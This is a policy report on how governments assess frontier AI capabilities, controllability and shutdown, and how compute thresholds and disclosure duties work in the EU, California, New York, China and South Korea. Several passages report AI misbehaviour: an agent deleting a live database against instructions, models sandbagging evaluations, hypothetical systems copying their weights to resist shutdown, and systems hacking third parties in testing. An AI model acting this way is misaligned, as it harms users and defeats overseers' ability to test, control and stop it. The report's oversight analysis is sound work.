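# Government oversight of AI systems: assessing capabilities, limits and the ability to shut them down

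## What a government needs to know about an AI system

Government oversight of AI means finding out what the AI systems on a country's territory can do, whether they stay within their limits, and whether anyone can stop them quickly. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write text and code and operate a computer, whereas older software did one job. The company that trains a model is its developer (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). An organisation that uses the model in its own service or work is a deployer, and it usually knows much less about the model than the developer.

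### From training to use

Developers train frontier models rather than writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other material. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes this material, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units when it makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, so they have to test it.

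Laws often classify AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Training compute is a rough measure of capability, and it is becoming less accurate because some of the recent improvement has come from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which the measure leaves out.

Once training ends, the model is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett also notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large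 data centres, a government has a much better chance of finding the sites where frontier training happens than of finding every copy of a model.

People rarely use a bare model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Two systems that use the same model can behave quite differently because one has a filter or web connection that the other lacks. An authority that tests only the model therefore learns only part of what it wants to know about the system.

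### The forms a model takes in a country

In the simplest arrangement, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, often abroad. People use the model through the developer's app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can see this traffic and cut it off. In another arrangement, a cloud reseller runs the model in its own data centres and sells access to its customers. British organisations increasingly get advanced AI in these ways, through software subscriptions and cloud services, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

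A licensed copy runs on the customer's own machines under a contract, so the developer may see little of how it is used. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and there may be no contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one is monitoring.

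Any of these can include an agent, which is a model with tools and permissions that let it take a series of actions on its own. The permissions matter as much as the model, because an agent that can read a calendar and one that can move money may use exactly the same model.

Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released, is the hardest form of deployment to see. Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* internal systems that run with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with wider powers, such as changing experimental code or launching new training runs. They count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this leaves out models sold to the public that also do sensitive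 work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining its infrastructure. A definition that includes these models is safer for an authority, because the company may be using a product already on the market for work that no customer has used it for.

### Three questions with separate answers

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, in which the testers try to get the most out of it. Whether the system stays within its limits depends on its controllability, meaning how reliably it follows instructions, keeps to its permissions and accepts correction or interruption. Shutdown ability is the demonstrated capacity to stop all or part of the system within a known time.

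A skilled AI system may still disobey instructions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. A test of coding skill would not have predicted this. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones, which reduced what a disobedient agent could reach but did not ensure that agents would follow instructions.

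A good result in one area does not rule out problems in another. A model that follows its user's instructions exactly will also follow a criminal's, so its capabilities can be dangerous even if it scores well on controllability. An open-weight model may behave well in every test and still have no mechanism for shutting down all its copies. A shutdown procedure that takes ten minutes can work perfectly and still be too late to stop an agent that can empty a database in ten seconds.

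The three questions have separate answers, but the evidence for them is connected. In experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A low capability score is therefore reliable only if the model did not underperform in this way during the test. Capabilities also affect whether a system can be shut down. Barnett considers future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. A successful shutdown drill with last year's model would prove little about such a system, so an authority has to ask all three questions again when the model, its tools or its permissions change.

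A loss-of-control incident occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set and the operator does not promptly stop it. This is a much lower bar than the scenario in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control. In February 2026, the report judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for that scenario. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing.

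### One agent in one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage outpatient appointments. The agent reads patient records, moves bookings and sends messages to patients. A foreign developer trained the model, and a cloud company runs it and sells the hospital access to it. One night the agent starts cancelling appointments it should have left alone. Information about the system and the ability to shut it down might be divided as follows.

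| Party | What it knows | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, its own test results, faults that other customers have reported | The model for all customers, as far as its contract with the cloud company allows |
| Cloud company | Which customers use the model, when and how heavily | One customer's access, or the model on all its machines |
| Hospital | The agent's tasks and permissions, and which patients lost appointments | The agent's account in the hospital's own systems |
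| Health authority | What the others report | Nothing directly; it can order the others to act if the law lets it |

The hospital notices the cancellations first, and blocking the agent's account is probably the fastest remedy. But that stops only one agent. If the fault lies in a new version of the model, agents in other hospitals will keep cancelling appointments, and the first hospital can't tell how many there are. The cloud company could cut the model off for everyone, but it may not know what its customers use the model for and might shut down something an emergency ward relies on. Neither shutdown would restore the cancelled appointments. The developer may recognise the fault at once from its own tests, but it can't say which patients to call because it has never seen the hospital's records.

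If the hospital had downloaded an open-weight model onto its own servers, the cloud company would not appear in the table. The developer would still have its knowledge of the model, but only the hospital would be monitoring that copy or able to shut it down.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, proposes that responsibility should follow each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. That seems right for the hospital, which should be responsible for what it let the agent access, not for how the developer trained the model. But this only helps if the authority knows before an incident who can shut off each part of the system and whether anyone has ever tried doing so.

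### Why authorities depend on developers

Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes over AI, lists seven sources of this information imbalance, including access to the model, the training data, internal documentation, logs of actual use, computing power and tools for analysis. The study also cautions that access to the model and the data does not by itself show how the system behaves in use, which matters to regulators as much as to litigants. An inspector with a full copy of the weights would still lack the logs, the reasons behind design choices and perhaps the machines to run the model on.

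A government also can't easily build its own model to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, compared more than £2 trillion in yearly AI spending worldwide with £80 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. The institute has little need to match worldwide spending because testing costs far less than building, but it competes with AI companies for the same experts and chips.

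When an AI product is on sale, regulators can learn about it from user reports, press coverage and the work of outside researchers. Kwon and Casper observe that a system used only inside the company that built it provides none of these sources, so regulators face a circular problem: they need information to begin oversight, but only oversight could compel the company to disclose it.

Other regulators also rely on the companies they regulate. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and the US Food and Drug Administration, to which drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. In aviation, a manufacturer must have a new airliner design certified before airlines can use it, although US authorities delegate part of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff.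 Some proposals for AI would give such work to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government certifies to check developers' safety claims. The timing of these arrangements, with information reaching the authority before the product reaches the public, carries over to AI fairly well, but the measurements do not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that redesigning institutions will not produce an equivalent of counting centrifuges or measuring isotope ratios for a thinking system. An inspector can count chips to estimate a developer's computing power, but cannot tell from the count whether its model obeys.

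Few governments have much of this in place. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Around a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth had them for limiting permissions and controlling deployment. Public information may leave out what security services do in secret, but a hospital could not rely on secret arrangements.

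### Whether to act before harm occurs

One side of the main disagreement wants binding duties set in advance. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, calls for AI companies to consider the public interest when making decisions. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Metreweli asked developers in December 2026 to open their models to independent testing before release, and wants such testing to become an established requirement, like safety assessment in aviation and medicines. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the central reason: "Released models cannot be recalled." Barnett argues more generally that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too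 late to act.

Dickinson (2026) makes the opposing case in *Law Proofing the Future*, finding the same cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation in the response to the printing press, the elevator and comic books. Dickinson argues that regulators cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules for a technology that is still changing. The largest companies also tend to shape such rules to suit themselves, and officials may enforce them selectively. The rules are hard to update, and they can lock in early designs and stifle experiments whose benefits nobody yet sees. Dickinson would rely on general law, such as liability for harm, contract and fraud, which courts can adapt case by case.

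The day after Metreweli's speech, Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected a testing law. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to the models it needs for its defence if it imposed its own rule. The government prefers an international agreement but is keeping the option of acting sooner. In the United States, the White House and leading AI companies have issued a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomes it as in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open.

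Whether Dickinson's patience is reasonable depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. It looks reasonable for a missed appointment, because courts can compensate the patient, but they can do little about a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Dickinson's argument also needs to address a weakness in general law, which requires a claimant to prove what went wrong when the developer and the deployer hold most of the proof. Advocates of early duties face a problem too, because a mandatory test is only as good as the science behind it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in the world. The objection about ignorance therefore weighs more heavily against detailed design rules, or against the bills that would require a kill switch, than against a duty to hand over information.

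California has built its policy on that difference. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, and the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, followed the same year. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. This requires the state to be able to check the companies' claims, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

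## Which systems are covered and what companies must disclose

A government can check a company's claims only if the law covers that company, so legislators look for a criterion that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it starts training, and that an outsider can confirm. Bommasani and colleagues sort the options into four kinds: properties of the developer, such as revenue or number of employees; the resources used to make the model, including training compute; the model's capabilities, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities; and its impact, such as how many businesses use it. They advise legislators to choose a criterion that fits the law's purpose. For example, they recommend company size for a law meant to spare start-ups, and test results for the relevant capability for a law meant to prevent misuse.

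Timing complicates this advice, because a developer can estimate training compute when it budgets for a model, before training begins, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A government that wants early warning therefore has reason to use compute as its measure, even if its concern is capability.

### The lines now in the law

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and, at a higher level, models "with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidance sets the threshold for the lower level at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reproduces Articles 51 to 56, a model reaches the higher level if it has "high-impact capabilities"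 or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria the European Commission names include capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A company can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

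California's compute threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, so a company cannot contest it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A developer counts as "large" and has many more duties if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds.

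| Law | What brings a model or company under it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
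| New York, RAISE Act | Same numbers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | In force since August 15, 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations plus further conditions, for its safety duties | In force since January 22, 2026 |

Older general-purpose models in the EU have more time. For those on the market before August 2, 2025, the Act applies from August 2, 2027 (European Commission, 2025).

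### Estimating a model's training compute

There is a simple rule for estimating the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each.

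Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13). That is 3.6 times the EU's upper threshold but 36% of California's, so the developer could have to complete a full risk assessment under EU rules even though SB 53 would not apply. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to cross California's threshold.

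An authority that doubts a company's figure can check it by calculating from the hardware used. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the first estimate. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lets providers use either method. The inputs still come from the company, but cloud contracts and electricity bills are harder to alter afterwards than a figure reported on a form.

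Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule should count only the active parameters. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. A press release could describe either model as having 400 billion parameters, so readers can't tell which law applies from the total parameter count alone.

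A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model under the EU guidelines if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, Technology's Legal Edge reports. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Few modifications today come close, and a supplier adapting the model to manage hospital appointments will not. California's law has a similar effect. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the state's threshold when training the model, so someone who downloads a very large model and removes its safeguards using little computing power is not a frontier developer.

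### What the lines miss

Training compute figures don't include the computation a model uses to answer, which can vary a hundredfold. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10^14 operations to process 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^16 to process 100,000.

A small model can also gain ability through distillation, which means training on a larger model's outputs. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's upper threshold. The AI Act partly addresses this in recital 111, which counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. But a company that buys the outputs through another company's API may not know how much computing power was used to generate them. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, and doesn't mention synthetic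 data.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. Companies train with more computing power every year, so more models exceed it, including some no longer near the frontier. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so models that would once have exceeded the threshold now stay below it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) concludes that compute should set a floor, while tests for dangerous capabilities should determine how strictly to treat the most capable systems.

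The first of these problems is already pressing in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had urged it to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that planned a review of the compute threshold for that year and gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria. That order seems unfortunate. Raising the threshold would relieve companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also leave capable models that need less compute further below it, and the Commission would then need good criteria for designating those models individually.

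California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass them.

Under a revenue threshold, a new company that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing can train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still not count as large. SB 53 would require it to publish a few basic facts about the model and forbid it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and New York's are limited in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues would probably say that the threshold serves one purpose, sparing small firms, but undermines another.

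Internal deployment falls partly outside all of these laws. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, unless the use is purely internal, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a systemic-risk model. A company that uses a systemic-risk model in its Paris office would therefore have trouble arguing that the use is exempt. The EU's case for applying the Act is much weaker if the company uses the model only in San Francisco.

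Covering foreign developers in law is easier than enforcing the rules against them. The EU's rules apply wherever the provider is based, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there, except for open-source models without systemic risk. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, but does not require the developer to have an office there. Neither approach gives an authority much leverage over a company that publishes its model weights, earns nothing in the country and ignores official requests. The authority can then turn only to the local firms that run the model, which do not have the developer's test results.

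### What the EU requires, and when

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, providers of general-purpose models have four duties. They must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. They must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content using an official template.

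The technical documentation is more detailed than the public summary. Annex XI of the Act requires the architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data sources, compute and known or estimated energy use. But much of this stays in the company's files until an official asks for it. Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or other companies unless the model has systemic risk.

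In the hospital example, the information for companies that build on a model would go to the firm that made the scheduling agent. The hospital would receive it only if it had built the agent itself or if its contract required that.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for companies with systemic-risk models. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. Article 55 also requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will reach it. This is the earliest warning required under any of the Western laws, and it can come before training has finished.

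The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes what a risk assessment should look like, which the Act does not specify. Companies that sign the chapter write a framework for managing four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They give the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

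Companies also send the AI Office a model report for each model. The company describes the model, how it tested the model and which safeguards it added, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes any reports from outside evaluators. The report also describes how people use or will use the model, including to develop or oversee other models, so it covers internal deployment too. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. Companies must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

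Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that stays out, or leaves, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. That company will probably get more questions than one that signs.

### California and New York

SB 53 builds on safety frameworks that the largest developers already had, which were mostly voluntary commitments before the law. Toh and Jain cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples. Each framework sets capability thresholds in advance and calls for stronger security and release controls when a model reaches them. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company has to add specified protections before going further.

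California requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages risk from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

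These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. The developer's activities must create a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An agent that cancels a few hundred appointments falls far below these thresholds, so a company could comply fully with the law without examining that kind of failure.

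Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Because the report isn't due until release, the state may read about a model's dangers at the same time as the first customers.

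A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule set by the company. The word "any" means that a company that has made no assessments does not have to submit a summary. It must still explain in its framework how it manages these risks, and if the framework promises assessments, skipping them is a violation.

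SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not give any agency a specific right to inspect that version. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for breaking their own frameworks. That penalty also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

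Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces these stages. Many descriptions of the Act from 2025 concern a text that lawmakers have since repealed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended Act closely tracks SB 53 but differs in a few important ways. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

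The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. Developers must send the internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

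New York also requires large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. In an emergency, an official may find those contacts more useful than a long framework. The company must renew the statement every two years or when something material changes, and failing to file can bring a small penalty of $1,000 a day. The developers share the office's running costs, and the office can write further rules, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks directly. A later bill, listed in New York State Senate records, would amend and renumber parts of the Act, so citations to its section numbers may need checking.

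### China and South Korea

China decides which AI services to cover mainly by their potential effect on public opinion. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials examine the model before launch. The company submits its assessment, information on its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and regulators can ask for more on the data and the algorithm during inspections. Businesses that build a public service on a filed model register separately and show which model they use. Chinese authorities therefore receive information before release that California receives only on the day of release. But the tests concentrate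 on political and unlawful content, and the Measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so most internal deployment is not covered.

The decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. The operator of a system that meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent, so the ministry has someone in the country to contact. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a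 grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

### When the Commission asks for more

The EU has gone furthest in letting officials ask follow-up questions. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply, the deadline and the possible fines. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons. Article 91 covers only the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to get information from the cloud company or the hospital in the earlier example.

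*Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model directly, after consulting the board of member-state representatives, if information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance or if the office is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not explicitly mention weights, and a company might dispute whether that phrase covers them.

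It is also unclear how early the Commission can test a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not specify when evaluations can happen, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. However, companies must notify the Commission while a model is still in development, so the Act clearly applies to some extent before release. A regulator planning to rely on early access would be wise to agree on it with the company first, because a dispute over the definition could easily continue past the launch.

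The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or misstates requested information, or refuses access. In the Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation regardless of company size. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

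So far, the AI Office prefers to hold technical dialogues with companies first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves formal powers, which include requiring a company to restrict or withdraw a model, for cases where dialogue is not enough. Limited staff may be part of the reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. If tens of models now exceed the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, the unit has roughly one person per model, but a serious evaluation needs a team.

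### Is disclosure enough?

California's law is mostly a disclosure law, and Bommasani and colleagues supply much of the argument for it. Governments need information to buy AI systems, decide whether further rules are necessary, and choose where to send a small number of investigators. Publishing that information also helps citizens, journalists and academics look for harm, which they often notice before officials do. Disclosure may also change how companies compete, since the public can see when a developer skips a test its rivals perform. Developers were disclosing much less than they could. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 major developers average scores of 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about the measures they took to reduce them, and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

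The most common objection is that disclosure reveals trade secrets, since a description of training data or methods can save a rival months of work. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that the company can give sensitive information to the government alone if the government keeps it secure. The laws largely follow this advice. Article 53 requires documentation to be kept confidential, and California exempts internal-use summaries from its public records law and limits access to staff who need to know.

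That answers most of the objection, but only if the government can keep the information secure, and an office that collects risk assessments from every frontier developer is an obvious target for spies. California's office receives only summaries, so a thief would learn little from them, but unfortunately officials also learn little. A state that wants enough detail to check developers' claims will have to invest in protecting that information.

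Companies also object to the amount of reporting. A developer active in all three places has to prepare model reports for Brussels, quarterly summaries for Sacramento and, from January, much the same summaries for New York, along with an ownership statement. Bommasani and colleagues answer that companies already produce much of this information for themselves, and that governments can reduce the burden by avoiding duplicate reports. SB 53 partly does this by accepting a model card, the description that developers usually publish with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required facts. The paperwork is unlikely to overwhelm a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The stronger objection is that the safety researchers who would write three overlapping reports would otherwise be running tests. A common form accepted in all three jurisdictions would address this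 without reducing what companies disclose.

In the United States, a disclosure duty can also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Bommasani and colleagues write that courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if it concerns "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not unduly burdensome. A release date is factual in this sense, but an assessment of whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths involves judgement. SB 53's requirement to disclose such assessments is its most useful part, but may also be the most open to legal challenge.

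Other critics think disclosure achieves too little and warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this criticism, describing transparency as a foundation for accountability that often needs separate verification. Their report therefore doesn't really support relying on disclosure alone, although it is the best source of arguments for starting with it. Outsiders can use a published summary to catch a company that contradicts itself or leaves out a test, but they can't use it to judge whether the test was any good. None of the five laws requires companies to hire an independent body to find out, although some proposals would certify such bodies.

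The table lists the information an authority would need to answer for a system like the hospital's agent, and the law under which it could obtain each item. It covers the general duties on developers described above. The EU also has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which may eventually supply more information about deployers. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

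| Fact the authority needs | Law that obtains it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who the developer is, who owns it and whom to call | New York, in most detail; the EU and South Korea through local representatives of foreign firms | California asks only for a website and a way to make contact |
| That a company is training a very large model | EU, within two weeks of the company knowing it will cross the line | California and New York get no notice of the model until release |
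| Training compute | EU, on request | No duty to report the figure in California or New York |
| Training data | EU, through a public summary and documentation; China, at filing or inspection | SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover it |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | EU, through documentation and model reports; California and New York, as public summaries from large developers | Full results, unless the Commission demands them |
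| Whether the model keeps to its limits | EU, for loss-of-control risks; California and New York, if the failure could be catastrophic | Everyday failures, such as wrongly cancelled appointments |
| How the developer uses the model internally | EU, from companies that signed the Code; California and New York, as summaries of any risk assessment | A list of the internal systems and their permissions |
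| Which public services use which model | China | No such register in the EU or the two states |
| What each deployer allows its agents to do | No law | All of it |
| Where every copy of the weights is | No law | All of it |
| Who can stop each part of the system, and how long it took in a drill | No law | All of it |

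## Testing what a system can do

Officials who read a developer's test results or run their own tests need to know how a capability evaluation works, because most mistakes in one don't show in the final score. Testers begin with a harm they fear and choose tasks that represent it. They give the model enough tools and effort to perform at its best, compare it with people working without it, and score the attempts. Finally, they decide what the score rules out, which causes most of the disagreement.

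### Naming the harm

A testable question about cyberattacks specifies the attacker, the target and what the attacker already has. "Can this model help with a cyberattack?" is too vague, because almost any model can help a little. Suppose the health authority in the hospital example worries that a criminal with modest skills will hijack the scheduling agent and use it to lock the hospital's records. The testers would then start the model inside the hospital's network, where the agent already has an account, and give it no expert help.

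Different kinds of attacker may call for completely different tests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that members of terrorist organisations are not usually elite scientists or engineers. Experimenting also exposes them to surveillance, so they tend to adopt technology already on sale or in wide use. A sensible test of this threat gives a beginner a public chatbot. An intelligence service has experts and may be able to run a stolen model without its safeguards, so a test with beginners would reveal very little about the danger from such a service.

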